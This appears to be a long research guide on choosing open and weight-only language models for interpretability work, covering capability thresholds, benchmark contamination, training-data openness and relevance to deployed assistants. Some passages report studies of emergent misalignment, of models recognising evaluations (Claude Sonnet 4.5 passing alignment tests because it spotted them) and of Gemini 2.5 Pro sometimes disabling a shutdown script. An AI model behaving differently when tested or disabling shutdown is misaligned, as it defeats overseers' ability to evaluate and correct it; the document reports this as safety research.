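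Studying a rare behaviour takes many outputs, even when the model shows it. A researcher who wants 100 examples of something that happens 1% of the time should expect to generate about 10,000 outputs, compared with about 500 from a more capable model that does it 20% of the time.

### Whether findings change with size

If small models do a task in the same way as large ones, a researcher loses little by choosing a small one. Researchers have compared model sizes directly for a few behaviours, and found that small and large models work the same way for some but not for others.

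The most encouraging evidence comes from simple language tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Tom went to a shop and that Tom gave a drink to someone, and should predict "Anna". Abilities, and the types of component behind them, emerged after similar amounts of training at every size, and the same algorithm could reappear in larger models. Individual attention heads took over each other's roles during training, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Someone who had studied only a small Pythia could therefore have correctly described the algorithm in a larger one, but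 not which heads implement it. Similarly, in Trott's later work on repeat runs, the heads he tracked appeared at a steady time but not always in the same layer. Both studies chose tasks that small models can do, so they provide no evidence about abilities that small models lack.

How models represent truth depends on their size. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested Llama 2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters on simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country. True and false statements separated along a direction in the activations, and changing the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. Larger models represented something closer to truth across topics, whereas smaller ones tended to represent features of a particular kind of statement. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that separating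 true from false reliably takes two dimensions, partly because negated statements behave differently, and that this held in four models of 7B to 13B from different developers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that not all models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models represent it more strongly, particularly under negation. Failing to find a truth direction in a weak model therefore doesn't show that language models lack one.

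Emergent misalignment occurs in much less capable models than early experiments suggested. The term describes a model that gives harmful answers on unrelated topics after being fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In the earlier experiments, downloadable models showed the effect weakly and often gave incoherent answers. To make it easier to study, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on text such as bad medical advice. Their best versions gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying coherent more than 99% of the time. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and in models as small as 0.5B parameters, although the smallest showed it less often. Earlier work had used a 32B model, so the apparent capability threshold depended partly on the training data. A team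 that saw no effect in a small model fine-tuned on insecure code would have been wrong to conclude that the model was too small to show it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, seems to grow steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 models from four families, from 0.27B to 70B parameters. Probes did better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, with no size at which the ability suddenly appeared. This suggests that small models represent the distinction weakly, but probe results don't show that models act on it. The probes may also be detecting superficial differences between test prompts and ordinary ones, such as formatting.

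Other results appear only in models above a certain level of capability. In the Pythia experiment on term frequency, the correlation appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Long tasks that a model must carry out by itself require much more capable models. Artificial Analysis tested models on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, completed 34%. Most open-weight models completed under 10%. A researcher who wants to explain how models carry out scientific work therefore has very few downloadable models to choose from.

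A model's near-zero score on a task can be partly due to how the task is scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models improve smoothly with size under a less strict measure. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability 0.8, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Terminal-Bench-Science counts a task only if every test passes. A researcher should therefore also record a graded measure, such as the success rate per step or the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers, because a model that fails the whole task may still do one step well enough to study.

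Simple attention patterns and short grammatical or copying tasks have no threshold that matters in practice, since models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters already do them. Emergent misalignment has a low threshold, at or below 0.5B parameters with suitable training data. General truth representations and evaluation awareness strengthen gradually with model size, so a small model shows them only faintly, and any cut-off is the researcher's choice. Real thresholds apply to behaviours that need broad knowledge or many correct steps in a row, including many that safety researchers care about most, such as long-range planning and sustained deception.

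A parameter threshold from one model family also doesn't carry over to another. The 2.8B figure comes from models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, and a newer model of the same size may have been trained on ten or twenty times as many.

### What interpretability researchers had studied by 2024

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lagged behind the available models. For each of 184 papers from a recent survey of the field, they noted the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a test of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They filled in missing scores from similar models, then compared the scores over time with those of the best open-weight and closed models.

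Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, 60.6% used models that scored under 40%. After correcting for guessing, a model that scores 40% solves about a fifth of the questions. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or above. Two recent ones used Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, which trailed Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model at the time.

The survey classifies each paper by its largest model, which understates the problem when most of the work was on a smaller one. But the survey may also overstate the problem, because MMLU measures exam knowledge, and a model can score near chance on it while still predicting "Anna" reliably. Using a small model may not have weakened a paper on a copying task at all.

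Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering is part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. They had some stake in this explanation because they built software and a shared computing service to make such models easier to work with. The survey can't separate this cause from habit, the wish for quick experiments and the need for Pythia's checkpoints, which would produce the same numbers.

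No later count on the same measure seems to exist, so the 60.6% covers the field only up to 2024. It is probably out of date as a measure of absolute ability. The Goodfire studies of preference data used Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B, which both score well above 40% on MMLU and run on a single GPU. But the gap between such models and the strongest downloadable ones may not have shrunk, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and hardly anyone can run it.

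### The gap in December 2026

People who say that fully open models are too weak to study often have Pythia in mind. Ai2 puts the largest Pythia model, with 12B parameters, around chance on MMLU, which is about 25%. The formula then gives no solved questions, so a study of how Pythia answers exam questions would only be studying guesses. Pythia's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, is also only 2,048 tokens.

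Olmicro shows how much of this was due to Pythia's age. Ai2 reports that even the smallest Olmicro, with 275 million parameters, answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, and that all five sizes accept up to 64,000 tokens. On OlmoBaseEval, Ai2's set of question-answering, reading, mathematics and coding tests, the average score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the 2.7B one. SmolLM3 3B, from Hugging Face, scores 56.7 after training on 11.2 trillion tokens, more than twice Olmicro's 5.27 trillion. Hugging Face has also published how it trained SmolLM3, so this compares two open projects and doesn't settle how Olmicro compares with the best small models from Alibaba or Google. Among models whose developers had published enough for Ai2 to estimate training compute, only Falcon-H1, from another institute in Abu Dhabi, beat Olmicro with a similar amount.

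Olmicro is also useful for finding thresholds. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicted the score of the 2.7B model to within 0.3 points. A researcher could measure a behaviour at the four smaller sizes, predict its strength at the largest, and treat a large error as a sign of a threshold. But Ai2 pretrained the larger models on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so size and amount of training change together. In Pythia, every size was trained on the same text. Only one layer in five of an Olmicro model uses full attention. The rest are recurrent layers, which pass along a running summary of the text, so findings about attention heads in Llama may have no direct counterpart in Olmicro.

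At 7B and 32B, the evidence on Olmo's capability is mostly Ai2's own and about a year old. When Ai2 launched Olmo 3, it said the 7B Instruct model matched or beat Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 at a similar scale and "narrows the gap" with Qwen 3, so a gap remained. It made a similar claim about its 32B reasoning model and Qwen 3 32B, noting that Olmo had trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens. In December 2025 it released Olmo 3.1 after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which raised the 32B model's scores by 4 to 5 points or more on three reasoning and instruction-following tests and by over 20 on a fourth. Artificial Analysis gives the Olmo 3 models its highest openness score, 89 out of 100, but shows no current Intelligence Index score for them. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen 3.8, so the gap at these sizes has probably widened again.

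K2 Horizon 375B is the strongest candidate for closing the gap between fully open and weight-only models, but also the easiest to misjudge. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 47 on the Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Four days later, the company changed the index to version 4.3. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the leading open-weight models at the time, both scored 44 on the new version, according to a copy of the announcement in the newsletter The Code. Because the 47 and the 44 come from different versions of the index, they don't show that a fully open model had overtaken the best weight-only ones.

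K2 Horizon's score had fallen to 31 by 25 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The page doesn't name the index version, but the next one came out two days later, so the score is almost certainly from 4.3. Other models fell too, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 going from 62 to 48 after the same change. Artificial Analysis had replaced one benchmark with a harder edition and swapped a test of customer service at a bank for a broader one of office workflows. K2 Horizon had done well on the old banking test, scoring 34.0 against 34.6 for the much larger GLM 5.2 and 15.3 for MiniMax-M3, according to *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which built K2 Horizon.

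Version 5 followed on 27 October, with more private test questions and harder tasks. The table gives scores on both versions. The version 5 scores come from a 17 November copy of Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models. Scores are comparable only within a column, and a dash means that no comparable score was available for that version. Most of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, and "active" parameters are the ones used.

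| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | – | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B | 16B | – | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | 40B | 44 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1T | 42B | – | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 27B | – | 20 |
| **K2 Horizon 375B** | 375B | 23B | 31 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 18B | 42 | – |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4T | 95B | 40 | – |

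K2 Horizon trailed GLM-5.3 by 13 points on version 4.3 and trails it by 14 on version 5, so the gap has hardly changed. Size doesn't explain the gap. GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer total and active parameters than K2 Horizon and scored 11 points higher on version 4.3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has fewer active parameters and scores 15 points higher on version 5. Even Qwen3.8 27B, with about a fourteenth of the stored parameters, is two points ahead, though it does a similar amount of computation per token. K2 Horizon does match one larger open-weight model, Reflection's 501B Beam 1.0, at 18 points.

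A single index hides differences that matter when choosing a model for studying one behaviour. In IFM's own comparison, K2 Horizon beat GLM 5.2 on one test of using software tools (65.3% to 59.9%) but scored well below it on expert-level exam questions (32.0% to 41.1%) and research physics (8.6% to 20.9%). IFM developed K2 Horizon, took some of these figures from its own tests, and ran the model at high reasoning effort throughout. The results suggest that K2 Horizon is a reasonable choice for studying tool use but a poor one for studying how models solve physics problems.

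Mid-sized fully open models also trail weight-only ones. Artificial Analysis' Progress Index estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests, adjusting for each test's difficulty. The company's comparison of models with 4B to 40B parameters, *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*, gives Qwen3.8 27B an index score of 303 at its highest reasoning effort and 283 at its lowest. The fully open K2 Horizon MoVA 36B scores 281, although it uses only 4B parameters per token.

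Fully open models are still weaker than weight-only models from about 27B parameters upward. The difference is largest at the top, where the best weight-only model scores 46 and the best fully open model scores 18. At around 7B, a fully open model is roughly as good as the weight-only models of a generation or so earlier, which is enough for a great deal of work. If Ai2's comparison holds, Olmo 3 7B is capable enough for a researcher who would have been content with Llama 3.1 8B. Below about 3B, Olmicro shows no obvious loss of capability from being fully open when models have had similar amounts of training. It matches SmolLM3, though that doesn't rule out a stronger weight-only model of that size.

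## Checking what is known about the training data

A model can pass a capability test by remembering the answers if the test was in its training data. This contamination is common because popular benchmarks are on the public web, often with worked solutions, and developers train on much of the web. A researcher can search a fully open model's training text for the test questions, but has to infer from a weight-only model's behaviour whether it was trained on them.

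### How recall passes for reasoning

Suppose a model has memorised a competition problem whose answer is 12. To find out how the model works out the answer, a researcher changes one number in the problem, and the model stops answering 12. The researcher then patches activations from the original run into the altered run and finds that a few middle layers bring the 12 back. The altered problem may have stopped matching the memorised text, and the patched layers may carry information that identifies the original problem. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that these layers do the step of the calculation that uses the changed number.

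Both explanations predict the same patching result, so more patching on the same problem won't distinguish them. Correcting for guessing doesn't help either, because a model that has memorised an answer may give it every time. The explanations make different predictions only on problems the model has not seen, where it has no answer to recall.

### The dispute over random rewards

The best-documented case involves Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, and MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. The training method in dispute is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16. A program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

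Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker's scores with random ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true scores. In the paper's first version, rewarding only the format of the answer added 13.8 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1. These rewards often failed on Llama 3 and Olmo 2.

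Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, usually a fifth, clipping cancels any push further in the same direction. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so without clipping the pushes should roughly cancel out. With clipping, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can fall far enough to receive only upward pushes, but it can't rise far enough to receive only downward ones, because a rise of a fifth would take it to 1.02. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this included working through problems in Python-like code that it never ran, and the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

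Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 was retrieving answers it had seen, so they cut off MATH-500 problems partway through and asked models to continue. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. When shown the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any problems from LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems newer than the models.

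Wu and colleagues also tested random rewards on problems that no model could have memorised. They used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from small numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, then trained on 700 of them and tested on 300. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination, rather than strength in mathematics, explained the gains on MATH-500. But long arithmetic is also a different task from competition mathematics, so random rewards might fail on it for other reasons.

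The size of the gain is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with Alibaba's chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and 72.2% without it. If training started from a score near 50.6%, a gain of 21.4 points would only bring the model up to what it could already do without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that one irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations, and argued that training which improves reasoning should at least beat good prompting.

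Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed both main explanations. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. They also saw gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama 8B model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1. They proposed that the gains depend on how strong the model is relative to the problems, since a smaller Qwen2.5 model that was likely contaminated gained less.

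This shows that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains, but it may still contribute. QwQ is another Alibaba model, and Chen and colleagues write that the base and teacher models behind their Llama variant both show contamination on MATH-500. Their theory also explains less than they claim. With G answers in a group, of which n are correct, they calculate that random scoring loses a signal of n(G − n)/G on average. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is the entire signal that true scoring would have given. The formula therefore helps explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

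### Looking for the shortcut inside Qwen

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied interpretability methods to the dispute by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao's team had trained on spurious rewards. As training progressed, the model assigned higher probability to the memorised answers to MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text. In Llama and Olmo 2, both probabilities fell. Patching activations from the trained model into the original one recovered accuracy mainly through the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, and recovery dropped sharply after layer 20.

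Yan and colleagues then restored the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench in every version of the test. They also built a probe at layer 19 to detect leaked problems. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to answer, and on none of 100 LiveMathBench problems. When they damped the neurons the probe identified, only where it fired, the model failed 19 of the 128 problems.

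These results are good evidence that layers 18 to 20 matter for the gains on MATH-500. The evidence that those layers retrieve memorised answers is weaker, because Yan and colleagues classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That builds part of the conclusion into the label. The original model also solved 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems in the weight-swapping test, which suggests that many were problems it only sometimes got wrong. MinervaMath, the other benchmark they treated as contaminated, shows almost no sign of memorisation in Wu and colleagues' test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 0.37% of them, or one in 272. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and limit their claim to that family.

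Recall also can't be the only way random rewards help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of Olmo 2 with random rewards on prompts whose "question" was a string of random tokens. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompts contained only the random tokens. The training prompts contained no problem whose answer the model could recall, so the training seems to have drawn out skills or answer formats the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

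*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of research on noisy rewards, describes the cause of the gains as still unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost certainly saw much of MATH-500 in training, but it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from recall. Even without knowing that, an interpretability researcher can decide against using MATH-500 to study how Qwen reasons.

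### Tests that need only the weights

Wu and colleagues' completion test is the most direct way to check a weight-only model for contamination. The table shows some of their results, all obtained without a chat template and with the model always choosing its most probable token. The two middle columns give the share of problems for which the model saw the first 60% of the text and reproduced the rest exactly.

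| Model | MATH-500 completed exactly | LiveMathBench completed exactly | MATH-500 solved from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

A high rate of exact completion is strong evidence that the model saw the text, since a model is very unlikely to guess the second half of hundreds of questions word for word. But each question must be cut off early enough. When shown 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and both it and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of LiveMathBench, probably because the last few words of a maths question are often predictable.

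A low completion rate proves much less. Qwen3-14B-Base and its post-trained version solve the same share of MATH-500, but the base model completes nearly six times as many problems from a fragment. Post-training seems to have made the model less likely to continue a fragment, and there is no reason to think it erased the memory. Researchers should therefore run the test on the base model where the developer has published one. Exact matching also misses contamination by paraphrase, such as a rewritten problem with the same numbers. A model that has memorised a question doesn't necessarily rely on that memory when it sees the whole question.

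Wu and colleagues also measured how often models correctly answered problems they had seen only in part. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of MATH-500 and Llama 3.1 8B for 2.4%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the Llama base model solved only 1.6% of the full problems. The post-trained Llama is a fairer comparison because it solved 43.6% of the full problems. It still answered 15% correctly from the first 60% of the text.

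Researchers can also use problems written after the model's release, which it can't have memorised. If the model solves them, it has the ability they test, and a mechanism found on them isn't recall of those particular questions. But a drop in score measures contamination only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 72.2% on MATH-500 to 7% on LiveMathBench, while the post-trained Llama fell from 43.6% to 3%. Much of both drops must come from difficulty. A score of 7% also leaves too few correct answers to study.

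Changing the numbers in an old problem gives a new problem of nearly the same difficulty. If the model gives the old answer, it is recalling. If it gives the correct new answer, it may still be following a memorised solution step by step, and whether that counts as reasoning depends on the claim. For a mechanistic study, the most useful step is to repeat the patching on the new versions and see whether the same components matter.

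Comparing model families can show that a finding depends on the model, as when random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. *Spurious Rewards* recommends comparing families, and also running random rewards as a control for any new training method. The comparison can't show which difference between the families is responsible. Two families can also share a flaw, since their developers trained them on text from the same public web. If a finding appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma on an old benchmark, all three may have memorised the benchmark.

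These tests can rule out recall of the particular problems a researcher uses, which is enough for most claims about mechanisms, though none can completely rule out recall in a weight-only model.

### What K2 Horizon's developer has released

Searching training data for test questions requires access to the files. The day after K2 Horizon's launch, Cornelißen found that the two datasets named on the model cards, one for pretraining and one for mid-training, could not be accessed, and neither appeared among IFM's 17 public datasets. The 7B model's card listed its checkpoints, data and code as already public, whereas the 375B model's card listed them as coming later. Anyone who chose the 375B model that week for its training history would have had only the final weights.

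The *K2-Horizon* report of November 2026 links to checkpoints for every model, including 68 for the 375B one, as well as logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. It lists five pretraining datasets totalling 21.6 terabytes, under names that differ from those on the September cards. So by the K2 Team's account, the missing checkpoints and pretraining data are now public. Nobody seems to have independently checked the files since Cornelißen did, so a researcher should try the downloads before planning a study around them.

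The later stages are less open, since researchers have to regenerate most of the data themselves. For the 375B model, these stages used about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training text and 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data, compared with 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. Where the software uses language models to write text, rerunning it will produce similar but not identical examples. These may be enough to repeat a stage of training, but they can't establish whether a particular test question was in the original data. This matters because the developer concentrates the mathematics, coding and agent tasks that benchmarks test in these later stages.

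The pretraining data takes up 21.6 terabytes, and four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens. That is about one byte per token, while uncompressed English text takes roughly four. Compression probably accounts for much of the difference. The models may also have trained on the same text more than once, and some of the data may be hosted elsewhere, because the report describes public sources and multilingual data that aren't listed separately among the five datasets. Before claiming to have searched the whole corpus, a researcher should count the tokens in the files and compare the total with the number used in training.

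### Training text written by other models

Even a complete, downloadable corpus can include text whose origins nobody outside another company can trace. The blog post *Open and Shut* gives the example of Olmo, whose pretraining data includes mathematical web pages that Ai2 selected with the help of annotations from Llama. Qwen generated some of the mathematics used later in training, and some of the harder reasoning examples came from GPT-4. The post's writer accepts the Llama annotations but asks whether Olmo still counts as fully open when such models generated some of its training text.

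The amount of synthetic text in training data can be small or very large. According to Ai2, two new sets of synthetic mathematics make up about 1.1% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The mix also contains other synthetic text. The K2 Team says that about 10 trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic.

Experiments that change the training data remain valid when some of the text is machine-written. If a team removes a set of documents, retrains the model and sees a behaviour disappear, those documents caused the behaviour, whether a person or a model wrote them. The Goodfire team could trace lost refusals to machine-written preference pairs because it controlled which pairs the model saw.

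Training data written by another model does weaken other claims. Suppose a researcher finds that Olmo explains its mathematics in a certain style and wants to know whether models develop this style from human writing alone. If Qwen wrote part of the mathematics in Olmo's training data, Olmo may have copied the style from Qwen, which may have acquired it in post-training that Alibaba hasn't described. The researcher can read the text that Olmo learned from but can't tell from it why Qwen wrote that way.

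Training on another model's output also weakens comparisons between model families. If Olmo was trained partly on Qwen's output, finding the same mechanism in both doesn't show that it developed independently in each. Pythia is safer for such a comparison because its developers collected the Pile before models like Qwen existed, though Pythia may be too weak to show the mechanism.

Contamination can also spread through generated text. If a model that has memorised MATH-500 writes practice problems for another model, it may produce altered versions of the originals, which a search for the exact wording would miss. Ai2 says it developed a new decontamination method to keep evaluation data out of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, and because the mix is public, outsiders can test how well the method worked. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation when they ran the completion test on the 7B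 Olmo 2 model, but the same test on Olmo 3 would be more useful to someone choosing a model now.

### A checklist for auditing a release

A researcher can do most of this in an afternoon, apart from searching a very large corpus.

1. Open the files for the exact model, size and version in the study. Download a sample from each dataset and load one early and one late checkpoint, then record the date and version.
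2. List every stage of training and note whether the developer has published the text itself, software for regenerating it, or nothing.
3. Compare the number of tokens in the files with the number the developer says it used. If the study concerns timing, check that the order of the training batches is public too.
4. Run a published evaluation on a downloaded checkpoint and see whether the score matches. A mismatch may mean that the file has the wrong label or that the prompt format is different.
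5. Search the text for the study's test questions, including reworded copies, and run the completion test on the base model as well.
6. List the models that wrote, rewrote or selected training text, and note whether their own training data are public.

If an item fails, the release may still suit a study whose claim doesn't depend on the missing files.

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) is a useful place to start. It assesses releases on 14 criteria, including training code, documentation, licences and scientific papers, and it assesses the base model's data and weights separately from those of the finished model. For example, it lists Llama 3.1 405B as the base of Ai2's Tülu, so a researcher can see that the documented post-training was applied to a weight-only model. None of the 14 criteria covers intermediate checkpoints or repeat runs with other seeds, so a model could do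 well on all of them and still be useless for studying how a mechanism develops during training. The June 2025 edition also predates Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon.

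## Weighing relevance to deployed systems and the tools available

Researchers who know that Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private often choose Qwen anyway. They usually say they chose it because people use it and tools for studying it already exist. Both are good reasons, but they often favour different models, because tools take time to build and the models in use keep changing.

### The argument from use

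The argument for popular models has four steps.

1. Interpretability serves safety if its findings hold for the systems people use, or for the more dangerous systems that will follow them.
2. A finding is most likely to hold for the model that researchers studied and for its close relatives.
3. People use Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which also resemble the leading closed assistants more than Pythia or Olmo do.
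4. So safety researchers should study Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Step 1 doesn't account for methods. A study can help safety by showing that a technique works, even if none of its findings about the model hold elsewhere. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argue that most insights into a model far from future systems aren't directly useful and mainly show which methods work. In one project they supervised, researchers found sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features made models invent answers instead of responding that they didn't know, or give that response to simple questions. The team value the project more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucination.

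Researchers can best test a method on a model that lets them check the method's results. For a method that identifies which training examples caused a behaviour, that means a model with public training data.

Step 2 is reasonable, provided "the model" means the exact version. If a company builds a customer-service assistant on Qwen3-8B, a finding about Qwen3-8B concerns the product directly. But if the company has fine-tuned the model on its own conversations, researchers need to repeat the test on the fine-tuned copy, which the company may not share. Training on Ai2's preference data made both Llama and Olmo models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so later training can weaken a property that matters for safety.

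Step 3 is weakest for closed assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the weights nor the full architecture of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders can't measure which downloadable model is most like them. A model's popularity is a poor guide to whether it resembles them. The model most likely to resemble ChatGPT is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, and the one most likely to resemble Google's Gemini is Gemma. Qwen may not be especially similar to either assistant.

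Developers can study their own closed models directly. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team treat this as an example for their own work, partly because it used interpretability to repair a test that had stopped working.

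Probes for evaluation awareness work better on larger open-weight models, which gave outsiders reason to expect that a large closed model would also represent the distinction between evaluation and deployment. But only Anthropic could show that weakening this representation changed how Claude behaved. Researchers can apply the procedure for making the vector to other models, but not the vector itself.

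Sometimes a researcher can learn about a closed model without studying any model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. Applying internal methods to Gemini required substantial resources, so they began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Varying a closed assistant's prompts may teach a researcher more about one of its behaviours than patching activations in Qwen.

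People who work on closed models also have access to training records. Nanda's team searched transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour, because anything the model learned in that stage should appear there. They found some evaluation awareness and signs of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". They also attribute the success of Lindsey's team partly to access to such transcripts. An outsider can come close to this only with a fully open model, by rerunning part of its reinforcement learning and saving the transcripts. For research that connects behaviour to training, working on Olmo is in some ways more like working at Anthropic than working on Qwen is.

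Step 1 also mentions systems that don't exist yet. Nanda's team expect that if the first truly dangerous systems arrive soon, they will look roughly like current language models. They concede that much interpretability work "doesn't transfer well" and suggest that people who expect bigger changes work on topics that have stayed relevant across architectures. One such topic is superposition, which researchers can study without a popular model. In superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

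The argument for choosing a widely used model is strongest when the research produces something specific to that model, such as a probe that monitors it. For a claim about language models in general, wide use is a weak reason to choose a model unless the researcher also has evidence that the claim transfers to other models.

### Nanda's advice and how it has aged

In September 2025, Nanda recommended Qwen 3 as a good default for people learning the field. Each model could answer with or without written reasoning, the models came in a good range of sizes, and most were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. He advised newcomers to prefer dense models because mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, are awkward to analyse, and because larger models need more hardware. He called Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent non-reasoning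 models, said he had heard bad things about gpt-oss and Llama 4, and warned that the best choice changes often.

Nanda favoured Qwen 3 for its capability and convenience. He didn't cite how many people used it or weigh access to training data, which makes sense for newcomers doing projects of a few days. Olmo 3 came out two months later and meets most of his criteria, since it is dense and Ai2 offers versions with and without reasoning. But it comes in only two sizes, so a researcher can't trace a behaviour from a very small model to larger ones. K2 Horizon comes in six sizes, although the 36B and 375B models are not dense. Interconnects picked out K2-V2 as a large dense model with a public history. It is an earlier 70B model from MBZUAI's LLM360 project and comes with its data and several checkpoints.

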